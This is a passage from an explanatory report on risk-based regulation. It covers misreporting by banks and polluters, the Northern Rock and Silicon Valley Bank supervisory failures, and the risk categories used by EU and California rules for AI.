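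Supervisors must approve each model a bank uses to estimate risk, and the bank must check it every year against actual defaults. But the models also use judgements, such as how good a firm's managers are, that an outsider can hardly verify.

### German banks and their borrowers

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses Germany's gradual introduction of the new approach. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models, and these made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over as much as five years. In the meantime, each of these banks had some loans for which the required capital depended on its own estimates and others for which it did not, and it reported default estimates for both.

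Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. Each bank estimated the chance that a company would default in the next year, but in the same year that estimate might determine the required capital at one bank and not at another. On average, the banks' estimates for the same company should have agreed. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined required capital. For a typical borrower, that cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

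The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012 the banks estimated an average default rate of 1.8 per cent for loans under the new approach, but 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of those loans defaulted each year. For the other loans they estimated 2.6 per cent, and 1.9 to 2.6 per cent defaulted. The financial crisis can't explain the difference, because the same banks in the same years were about right, or slightly too cautious, on loans where the estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

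The table shows how much capital the banks needed for every €100 of unsecured lending, and how much they would have needed if they had used the default rates that actually followed.

| Borrowers, by the chance of default the bank reported | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second lowest | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Second highest | €6.70 | €9.40 |
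| Highest | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The gap between banks' estimated default rates and the actual rates is widest for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital the most. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, with €24.4 billion of the increase in the lowest band of estimated risk.

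The under-reporting also matched the banks' incentives in other ways. Banks with less spare capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year, as did banks that relied more on lending for income. The group with the most capital did not under-report. Larger banks, however, under-reported less than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

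Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, a change that a supervisor might have noticed. The estimates did not change significantly when a loan moved to the new approach. Most of the underestimation was in new loans. By 2010, the actual default rate exceeded the predicted rate by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

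The banks seem to have known about risks that their estimates left out, because they charged more interest on the loans under the new approach, an average of 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent on the others. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Estimates can also be too low when every bank is honest, through an effect economists call the winner's curse. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk may offer the best terms and win, so the estimates on the loans that banks actually make would be too low. But a bank that won business this way should have charged a lower rate.

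The models that supervisors had approved were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. A score can therefore rank firms correctly and still understate the risk of nearly all of them. That might not matter to a food inspectorate, which only needs to know which firms to visit first, but it matters a great deal if the score determines how much capital a bank must hold.

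### American banks rating the same loan

Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern among 15 very large banks in the United States. Big corporate loans are often syndicated, or shared among several banks. From 2009, American regulators collected each bank's own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. The study covered 14,870 syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013 and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the banks sharing the loan.

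On average, the most optimistic bank's estimate was 25 per cent below the middle estimate and the most pessimistic bank's was 69 per cent above it. Banks with a capital ratio 1 percentage point lower tended to estimate the chance of default 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about 1 percentage point, which could make a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio appear as much as a third higher.

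Banks that are more willing to take risks might hold less capital and also judge their borrowers more optimistically. To test this, Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates still rose and fell with its capital. The link was weaker for borrowers listed on the stock market, because public information about them makes it harder for a bank to choose an estimate that suits it. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest those banks charged, which again suggests that lending staff were using information missing from the reports.

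This is weaker evidence than the German study in one respect, because it compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also still on a trial run, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Other studies of syndicated loans suggest caution in interpreting the disagreement itself. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, found that nine large American banks differed substantially but that only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attributed disagreement partly to incentives and partly to different models and private information. Honest banks can therefore disagree about a borrower, but the connection with scarce capital suggests that honest disagreement is not the whole explanation.

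### Limits on the models

The Basel Committee kept the models after the financial crisis but gave banks less freedom in using them. Under the Basel III rules it agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital is €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion. The committee also set minimum default estimates and stopped banks from modelling some other inputs for loans to large companies, such as the share of a loan they would lose in a default. The German evidence supports the last change, because under-reporting was much worse where banks estimated those inputs too.

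A floor limits what a bank can gain from optimistic risk estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Once a bank reaches the floor, lower estimates no longer reduce its capital requirement. Lending to safer borrowers doesn't reduce it either, which is close to the problem that led the committee to allow models.

The review article *Model-Based Capital Regulation* favours simpler limits, such as a leverage ratio, which sets required capital as a share of a bank's total assets, regardless of risk. A bank can't reduce that requirement by changing its opinion of a borrower. But it can replace safe assets with risky ones without needing more capital, so regulators usually treat the leverage ratio as a backstop to risk-based rules. How much weight each type of rule should have depends on whether banks are more likely to misstate their risks or to take more of them, and the German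 study does not compare the two. After the reform, banks using the models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the smaller banks that did not. Behn and colleagues also left open whether this extra lending was worth the thinner capital.

### English water companies

England's water companies have tested their own treated sewage since 2009, under a scheme called Operator Self-Monitoring. They sample the water leaving each treatment works and report the results to the Environment Agency, which uses them to judge whether the works complies with its permit.

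Critics say the companies are marking their own homework. Defra, the environment ministry, defended the scheme in a 2023 post, *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring*. It said that the agency also made its own checks, that the waste and chemical industries had monitored themselves for years, and that polluters should pay for the monitoring. Water UK, the companies' trade body, describes further safeguards in *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*. Samplers must go at random times and on different days, the people running the works get no notice, and accredited independent laboratories analyse the samples.

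These rules would stop a manager from cleaning up for a known test date if everyone followed them. In 2019 Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, concluded that Southern Water had manipulated its sampling and misreported how some of its works performed. The Environment Agency later opened its largest ever criminal investigation, into possible breaches at thousands of sewage works.

In response, Defra promised up to 500 more staff for inspections and about £55 million a year, partly to reduce the reliance on self-monitoring (*Inspection surge to crack down on water sector pollution*, 2024). The Environment Agency carried out 1,409 inspections in 2023/24, about 4,600 the following year and more than 10,000 in the year to March 2026.

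Inspectors found more than 3,000 permit breaches in the year to March 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *Inspections target smashed with 10,000 health checks on water network*. Roughly 2,200 visits found a problem that year, almost double the roughly 1,150 of the year before, because the number of visits more than doubled. The share of visits that found a problem fell from a quarter to 22 per cent, so the increase does not mean that the companies were polluting more. The total number of breaches is also a poor measure of how much sewage reached a river, because a breach can be anything from an illegal discharge to a failure to carry out required monitoring.

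The Environment Agency took the fall from 25 to 22 per cent in the share of inspections that found a problem as a sign that companies were looking after their sites better. They may have been, but the agency had also changed which sites it inspected. Its *4000 inspections and counting* (2025) explains that inspectors used to concentrate on the riskiest sites, such as treatment works, and had since extended their visits to many more pumping stations and sewer overflows. Suppose that 30 per cent of treatment works and 10 per cent of pumping stations have a problem. If a quarter of visits go to pumping stations and the rest to treatment works, inspectors will find a problem on 25 per cent of visits. If the share going to pumping stations rises to two-fifths, they will find one on 22 per cent, even though no site has improved.

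To measure a real change, the agency could draw a random sample of each kind of site every year and compare sites of the same kind across years. Counting breaches also doesn't show whether the companies' own test results are accurate, and doubt about their accuracy is the main complaint about self-monitoring. To check them, the agency would have to take its own samples from the same pipes at about the same times and compare the results.

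In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the government had set up to review the industry, published its final report, and the government then promised to replace self-monitoring with "Open Monitoring". Water UK notes that the government has not fully defined this but expects it to include a wider range of checks and samples. The companies had been asking for an end to self-monitoring for several years. They do not concede that the results are false, but argue that the public will never believe them.

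New instruments will help with part of the problem. Every storm overflow in England, where a mixture of rain and sewage can escape untreated, now has a monitor that shows when it is discharging. Sensors upstream and downstream of discharge points will track river water quality almost continuously. Water UK says these sensors are not precise enough to check chemicals such as ammonia against permit limits, so someone will still have to take samples.

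### Who pays the auditor

Regulators often try to verify the information firms supply by having an outside auditor check the firm. In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must send the pollution board a yearly audit, under a scheme the state's High Court set up in 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports the readings. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a company hires the accountants who check its books.

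Under the scheme, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors could hardly have been taking all the samples.

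Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment at 473 plants. At 233 randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the engineers secretly repeated readings at a sample of these plants too.

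The table gives the results for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of a chimney.

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants hiring their own auditor: within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Plants hiring their own auditor: only just within it | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor: only just within it | 39% | 14% |

"Only just" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Auditors who had not measured anything seem to have written down a figure that was legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings at the plants that hired their own auditor were falsely reported as within the limit, and the new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution where the plant had not hired them, so the change did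 not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured the plants' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Almost all of the improvement was in water, with no detectable change in air pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the board reserves its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. Some of the average effect comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped.

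Even so, this is a better result than the extra inspections in the same state produced, and it is one of the few cases in which researchers measured how a change in regulation affected the harm itself. Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract customers. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal whether the engineers who repeat the readings would eventually collude with the auditors. The changes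 also did nothing about the roughly three in ten plants that filed no audit each year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file.

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hires its own auditor. American lawmakers kept that arrangement when they reformed company auditing in 2002, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, had urged them to make companies change auditors regularly. The Gujarat evidence suggests that regular changes would not have been enough, because the state already had them.

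Randomly assigning auditors is harder in finance, where an auditor may need a year to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there. Repeating a measurement is harder still, because an engineer can test a chimney again within days but nobody can measure a borrower's chance of default a second time. A supervisor can compare the reports of banks that lend to the same company, but Plosser and Santos point out that banks might then report whatever they expect the others to report. Comparing banks' reports with an outside benchmark may work better. Behn and colleagues found less under-reporting of risk for the few German companies with a published credit rating, perhaps because a supervisor could have spotted the difference. But those companies made up only 0.1 per cent of the sample, and companies usually pay the agencies that rate them.

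## Why regulators missed or did not act on risks at failing banks

Accurate information prevents harm only if the regulator uses it. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, suffered a run in 2007, and Silicon Valley Bank, based in California, collapsed in 2023. The most serious warning signs at both banks were public. Northern Rock reported its rapid growth in its results, and bank analysts knew that Silicon Valley Bank had large losses on its bonds.

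Supervisors can fail to prevent such a collapse by scoring a bank as safe when it isn't, by seeing the danger and doing nothing, or by scoring every bank correctly but missing a danger that many banks share. The last two errors concern the remaining premises of the case for risk-based regulation, that regulators act on what they learn and that they can judge risks one organisation at a time.

### Northern Rock

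Northern Rock raised most of the money it lent to home buyers from financial markets instead of savers. *Northern Rock fallout continues*, a Risk.net report, put the share at 72 per cent. Before the run, the rating agency DBRS noted that securitisation (selling bundles of mortgages to investors) supplied 40 per cent of the bank's funding, up from 18 per cent in 2001. While investors kept buying, the bank could grow as fast as it could find borrowers. Its assets reached £88 billion in June 2006, almost 24 per cent more than a year earlier, according to MPA's *Northern Rock unveils interim results*.

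In August 2007 Northern Rock could no longer borrow enough in the markets it relied on for funding. The Bank of England made it an emergency loan in September, which frightened savers into the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times, according to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*. The government nationalised Northern Rock early in 2008.

By the usual measures of risk, the bank had looked like a careful lender. Only 0.45 per cent of its mortgages were three months or more in arrears, less than half the industry average. Its main capital ratio was 7.7 per cent, above its own target of 7.5 per cent. DBRS also pointed out that the bank's assets were close to 50 times its equity, or about £2 of its owners' money for every £100 of assets. The capital ratio and the equity figure are consistent because the capital rules gave mortgages a low risk weight. But neither measures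 how long the bank could survive if investors stopped lending to it.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) classed Northern Rock as a "high impact" firm, one whose failure would do serious damage. Yet in February 2006 a review panel concluded that the bank merited the lightest regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's supervisory team had proposed two years.

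After the run, the FSA asked its internal auditors to investigate, and in March 2008 it published a summary of their report. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, quotes their finding that staff had kept no formal records of key meetings before the 2006 review, so nobody could fully reconstruct the decision. The auditors also found that the FSA had not required supervisors to give its panels any developed financial analysis, which might have shown the panel that the bank planned to grow aggressively with money borrowed in the markets.

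Supervisors were supposed to keep monitoring Northern Rock between reviews. According to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), they held eight meetings with the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007, with none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings each over the same months of 2007. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, a plan for dealing with the risks that supervisors have identified.

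Until June 2006, the FSA department that supervised Northern Rock dealt mainly with insurers. The next team had one other major firm, also an insurer, and the bank was supervised alongside other deposit-taking banks only from February 2007. Three heads of department were responsible for it during the period, and the Birmingham Post reported that none of them had met the bank since January 2005. The supervisory team did not record the growing risks of 2006 and 2007 in the FSA's database, where senior staff might have noticed them.

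The light rating therefore tended to persist, because it reduced the contact that might have corrected it. But the mistaken rating was only part of the problem. The auditors could not confirm that the FSA had applied its risk framework to Northern Rock properly, so the case is weak evidence of how well the framework would have worked if applied carefully. The department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 staff in four years, and the auditors worried that this had squeezed out some work, including work on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis, an assumption that more staff would not have corrected.

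British authorities also did too little about dangers they had seen. The FSA admitted there had been clear warning signals before the run on Northern Rock, and MPs concluded that it had failed to make the bank's board deal with them, according to politics.co.uk's *FSA blasted over Northern Rock “failure”*. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* reported that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank. They did some work on the gaps but did not treat it as a priority.

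### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew under the lighter rules that followed the 2018 law and was the 16th largest American bank at the end of 2022. After it failed, the Federal Reserve and its inspector general each published a review, and the Federal Reserve released many of its normally confidential letters to the bank. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, used these documents to reconstruct the supervisors' mistakes.

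The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years. Deposits without federal insurance made up 94 per cent of its total, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry, so most of its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had invested much of this money in long-dated government and government-backed bonds. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so a rise of 1 percentage point in interest rates would cut their value by about 6 per cent. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 0.75 points four times. By then the bank had given up the contracts that protected it against rising rates, and for most of its last year it had no chief risk officer.

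Capital rules hid Silicon Valley Bank's losses on its bonds. When bonds that the bank planned to keep until repayment fell in price, its regulatory capital did not fall unless it sold them. At the end of 2022, the bank reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. Its reported capital ratios stayed well above the minimum.

Supervisors misjudged this risk. The inspector general found that they were reassured because the US government was certain to repay the bonds, and overlooked that the bank would get much less cash if it had to sell them early. Nothing in the published letters shows that supervisors realised a slump in one industry could make many large depositors need their money at the same time. This happened in 2022, when start-ups began spending their savings as investment in them fell.

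Supervisors did find liquidity problems but acted slowly. From July 2022, the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test, because its assets had passed $100 billion. It fell short. Managers argued that the shortfall was "operational" and not real. Supervisors may have accepted this, and they took no action. When the bank's own models showed unfavourable results for liquidity and interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the business. Tarullo writes that "a redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine", yet supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

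The reviews do not establish why formal warnings and lower ratings came so late. The supervisors who dealt with the bank may have been too patient, or senior officials may have demanded too much proof before approving a downgrade. The first problem calls for tougher supervisors, and the second for a simpler approval process.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $24 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. A supervisor who had waited for the run to start would have had about two days to act.

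### Dangers that banks share

Northern Rock's borrowers were mostly paying their mortgages, and the US government would have repaid Silicon Valley Bank's bonds in full. Both banks failed because they lost their funding, which can happen to many banks at once.

Suppose that each of 50 banks has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year. If their troubles are unrelated, an average of one bank will fail each year, and the chance of ten or more failing in the same year is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all 50 rely on the same funding market, which closes one year in 50 and causes them all to fail, and that no bank fails in other years. Each bank still has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, so a perfectly accurate risk score for each bank would be the same in both cases.

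A bank that loses one lender can usually borrow from another, but not if every lender withdraws, as happened in the funding markets in 2007. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, admitted to MPs that its stress tests had left out a general crisis in the credit markets (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*). He also told them that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict.

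American mortgages were another shared exposure. Many banks held securities backed by pools of home loans. Some of these securities had the highest credit rating and a guarantee from a specialist insurer, so capital rules gave them very low risk weights. Tarullo explains that some of these insurers did little except guarantee mortgage securities. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and some insurers could not pay. Many of the banks' guarantees depended on the same housing market and the same few insurers, although each had looked like separate protection.

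A troubled bank can also spread losses to other banks when it has to sell securities quickly. The sale lowers the price, and banks that value the same securities at market prices have to report losses too. A risk score for one of those banks would have to include the chance that its competitors will be forced to sell.

Supervisors before 2008 mostly did not look for such connections. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, cite the FSA's own later review to argue that this was partly due to the accepted view among financial economists that a regulator had done enough if it kept each bank stable. In its early years the FSA did draw up a "risk map" that included industry-wide risks as well as risks at individual firms, but it had no specific legal duty to maintain financial stability.

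In 2023 the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in New York threatened other banks that resembled them. Both had grown fast on large uninsured deposits, and they failed within days of each other. First Republic had fewer uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates, but its depositors ran too, and regulators closed it more than a month later. Tarullo thinks First Republic might have survived if the other two had not failed.

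To find dangers that firms share, a regulator has to examine many firms together. It can give them all the same stress test, or examine one practice, such as lending against office buildings, at a range of banks at once. American supervisors call the second method a horizontal examination.

### Why supervisors hold back

Baldwin and Black used interviews with British regulators, official inquiries and earlier research to explain how agencies choose which risks to watch. They group the influences into ideas about risk, practical constraints such as staff and legal powers, and the need to keep public and political support. Tarullo examines the pressures on American bank supervisors. Neither work measures how much each pressure contributed to a failure, but the two banks' histories make some explanations more convincing than others.

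Tarullo starts with the difficulty of judging a bank's risks from outside. An outsider can learn how much a bank has lent on commercial property, but not how carefully it made the loans or what the buildings are now worth. A regulator can measure smoke from a chimney, but it can't measure a bank's chance of failing, so it uses indirect measures such as the capital ratio. A bank can also move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can change its products. These difficulties explain why banks need supervisors with access to their records, but they explain much less about these two failures, since the worst facts about Northern Rock's funding and Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were not secret.

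Tarullo's point about the secrecy of supervision itself seems more relevant. A bank that finds its supervisor too strict can complain to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress, but hardly anybody notices a supervisor who is too lenient until a bank gets into trouble, perhaps years later. Senior officials also have trouble noticing when their own staff are too lenient. Unlike people who live beside a polluted river, the analysts who knew about Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had no reason to press the regulator to act.

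Agencies give staff procedures to follow in order to control what they can't see, and Tarullo argues that these procedures may discourage supervisors from using their judgement, which is the reason for having supervisors. This fits the record at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors concentrated on how the bank managed its liquidity instead of how little it had. Baldwin and Black describe a similar danger with inspectors' checklists, which can leave no room for unlisted problems. They also warn of "model myopia", the tendency to watch only the risks that an established system scores.

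Supervision of Northern Rock had nearly the opposite problem. Supervisors did not follow existing procedures for keeping records and logging new risks, and the FSA's rules did not require the most important analysis. A rule requiring a page on how each bank funded itself would have helped. Procedures seem to do the most harm when they take up supervisors' time without making them examine the bank's finances.

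The clearest example of political pressure came before the financial crisis. In January 2006, American regulators proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. Tarullo's explanation is that almost nobody wants less lending in good times. Even groups that usually favour regulation may object, as community organisations did when regulators recently proposed higher capital requirements for mortgages with small deposits. In Britain, the FSA had to consider the competitiveness of the country's financial industry as well as consumer protection.

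But political pressure can't be the whole explanation. The mistakes at the three American banks that failed in 2023 went on for several years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo concludes that supervision is likely to fail occasionally even when the people in charge want it to be strict.

Baldwin and Black argue that regulators tend to concentrate on harms they will be blamed for. Immediate problems also draw attention away from unlikely ones. Before the crisis, the FSA was busy with the mis-selling of financial products and the aftermath of an insurer's failure. It spent little time on the possible collapse of a big bank, which its supervisors thought was remote, while thousands of customers were already complaining.

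Supervisors may delay acting on a troubled bank to avoid blame. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors had kept insolvent thrifts open to hide their own failure. He thought some also hoped to leave for better-paid jobs before the losses came out. Tarullo accepts that this happens but doubts that it explains much today. Banks may prefer to hire supervisors with a record of rigor, and some research casts doubt on whether supervisors go easy on banks to win jobs. Sam Woods was more worried in *Clinical supervision* (2026), a speech given near the end of a term as head of the Bank of England's supervisory arm. Woods thought the risk of capture, in which officials come to see things as the industry does, was unusually high because supervisors work closely with capable executives and share their interest in the bank's health.

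Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, has tried to limit blame by saying in advance what it would count as its own failure. It would count a consumer loss of more than £150 million but not one of less than £30 million. Whether it would count a loss between those amounts depends on who lost the money. Baldwin and Black question whether politicians and the public will accept these thresholds once people have lost money.

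### Cuts to American supervision

After the 2023 bank failures, almost everyone in American banking policy blamed supervision, but they disagreed on how to improve it. Since 2025 the banking agencies have chosen to supervise less. Tarullo cites press reports that in October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30 per cent, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was also cutting jobs.

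The same month, the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed to limit the "unsafe or unsound" practices they can act against, generally to those likely to materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. In April 2026 the Fed began requiring specific approval for every horizontal examination.

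Officials say that supervisors had spent too much effort on paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a June 2025 speech that concentrating on material financial risk meant paying less attention to "processes" and "documentation". Banks had long complained about supervisors' demands on both. Tarullo concedes that supervisors have sometimes overlooked a bank's finances because they were too busy with its procedures, and Silicon Valley Bank is a good example.

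But the bank's failure also shows why a rating that relies on reported capital and liquidity can mislead. The bank's reported capital was fine until it failed, while its missing risk officer and altered models were weaknesses in management and controls, which matter less under the new ratings. Telling supervisors to look harder at financial risk would help only if they also questioned the reported figures, and checking a bank's models might well count as "process".

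The cuts also come after years in which banks grew much faster than the agencies. The assets of the five largest American banking companies rose from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, which means they more than tripled after inflation. The number of examiners at the Comptroller's office grew by about 27 per cent over the same period. Fewer banks remain, and one large bank takes less work to examine than several small ones with the same total assets, but Tarullo doubts that this makes up the difference. Reviews of the 2023 failures also found that the teams at Signature and Silicon Valley Bank lacked the experience to supervise banks that were growing so fast.

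Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that extra supervisory hours save many times what they cost, which suggests that the cuts cost more than they save. But their estimate concerns small changes in hours and doesn't allow for any gain from dropping useless paperwork, so it can't settle the question. Results from the next year or two won't settle it either. After most of the supervisors left the Dallas district in 1983, thrifts there reported slightly better capital ratios while their lending became riskier.

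Tarullo wants larger changes than the agencies have considered, and suggests that using artificial intelligence to supervise banks may eventually be the best way to make up for shortages of expertise and the difficulty of monitoring staff.

### How foreseeable the failures were

The evidence about Northern Rock and Silicon Valley Bank comes from reviews conducted after the banks collapsed. Knowing the outcome makes the warnings stand out and the reasons for ignoring them look weak. When the FSA published its auditors' summary, Varma's *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* pointed out that supervisors can always be criticised with hindsight. The FSA itself said that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

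Tarullo adds that a review of failures leaves out supervisors' successes, such as when a bank quietly changed course after a warning. Reviewers also choose which facts to publish, and an agency reviewing itself may want to protect some of its officials.

Reviews that look only at failed banks can make a warning sign seem more reliable than it was, as some invented figures show. Suppose 20 of 1,000 banks will fail. A warning sign, such as very fast growth, is present at 15 of those 20 and at 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. A review of the failures would report that three-quarters had shown the sign, and readers would wonder how supervisors could have missed it. But a supervisor who acted on the sign would have intervened at 64 banks, 49 of which would have survived anyway.

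Some findings show that supervisors fell short of standards that applied at the time, whether or not better supervision would have saved the banks. Supervisors met with Northern Rock far less often than with the biggest banks during the same months, and the team supervising it had wanted an earlier review. Silicon Valley Bank failed its own liquidity test eight months before it collapsed.

Whether anyone could have predicted the failures is a separate question that needs evidence from banks that survived. Correia and colleagues found that, several years ahead, published accounts predicted failures better than supervisors' ratings did. This finding is more useful here than any single review, and it suggests that the ratings missed information available at the time. But most American banks that fail are small, so the finding may not apply to large ones, and a measure that predicts failure better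 than ratings do can still raise many false alarms.

Regulators could collect better evidence by also reviewing banks that did not fail. After a collapse, the inspector general could pick the ten banks that had most resembled the failed one two years earlier and examine how supervisors had treated them. If those banks had survived under the same light supervision, bad luck would have played a larger part in the failure than a review of one bank can show. If they had made changes that supervisors pressed for, the review would have found some of the successes that reviews of failed banks miss.

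## How rules for advanced AI use risk categories

Lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence must first decide what to classify. Food inspectors can simply score a cheese factory, because the factory that might cause the harm is also the place they visit. With AI, a company trains a model, a program that learns from a very large amount of data, and thousands of other firms may then build products on it. One product might write birthday verses and another might rank job applicants. The rules in force or under debate in December 2026 classify the use, the model, the company, or some mixture of these.

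### Uses and models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly classifies uses of AI. It bans a few, such as some kinds of scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. It treats others as high-risk, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Firms must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other uses carry no new duties. A model that is unregulated when it writes poems can therefore become high-risk when it is used to rank job applicants.

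A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee it. In most cases the company checks its own compliance, but some products need a certificate from an independent body. The company may also decide that a product whose use is on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, provided it documents its reasons. National authorities can investigate once the product is on sale. The tier depends on what the product is for and hardly at all on how well the company is run, whereas the quality of management counts for a lot in an English restaurant's hygiene score.

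None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies. The amendment kept the risk tiers. It also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without consent, as The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reported.

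General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, fit none of the use-based tiers, so legislators gave them a separate one. As adopted, the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue against the label. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold. The developer of a model with this label must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission's AI Office checks the developer's assessment. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance website, the omnibus did not change the date when the AI Office could start enforcing these duties, 2 August 2026.

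The amount of computation used to train a model, or compute, has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an auditor can check it against records of chip use, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. But compute is an input, and its relation to danger changes. If developers became three times as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below the European threshold. Chips would also get cheaper over that period, so companies far behind the leaders would start to train models above the threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models and cover ordinary ones.

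### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in Europe but none in California. A developer above the California threshold must publish a report before it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. If it also has revenue of more than $500 million a year, it counts as a "large frontier developer". According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), it must then also publish a framework for managing its risks and send the Office assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that only its own staff use.

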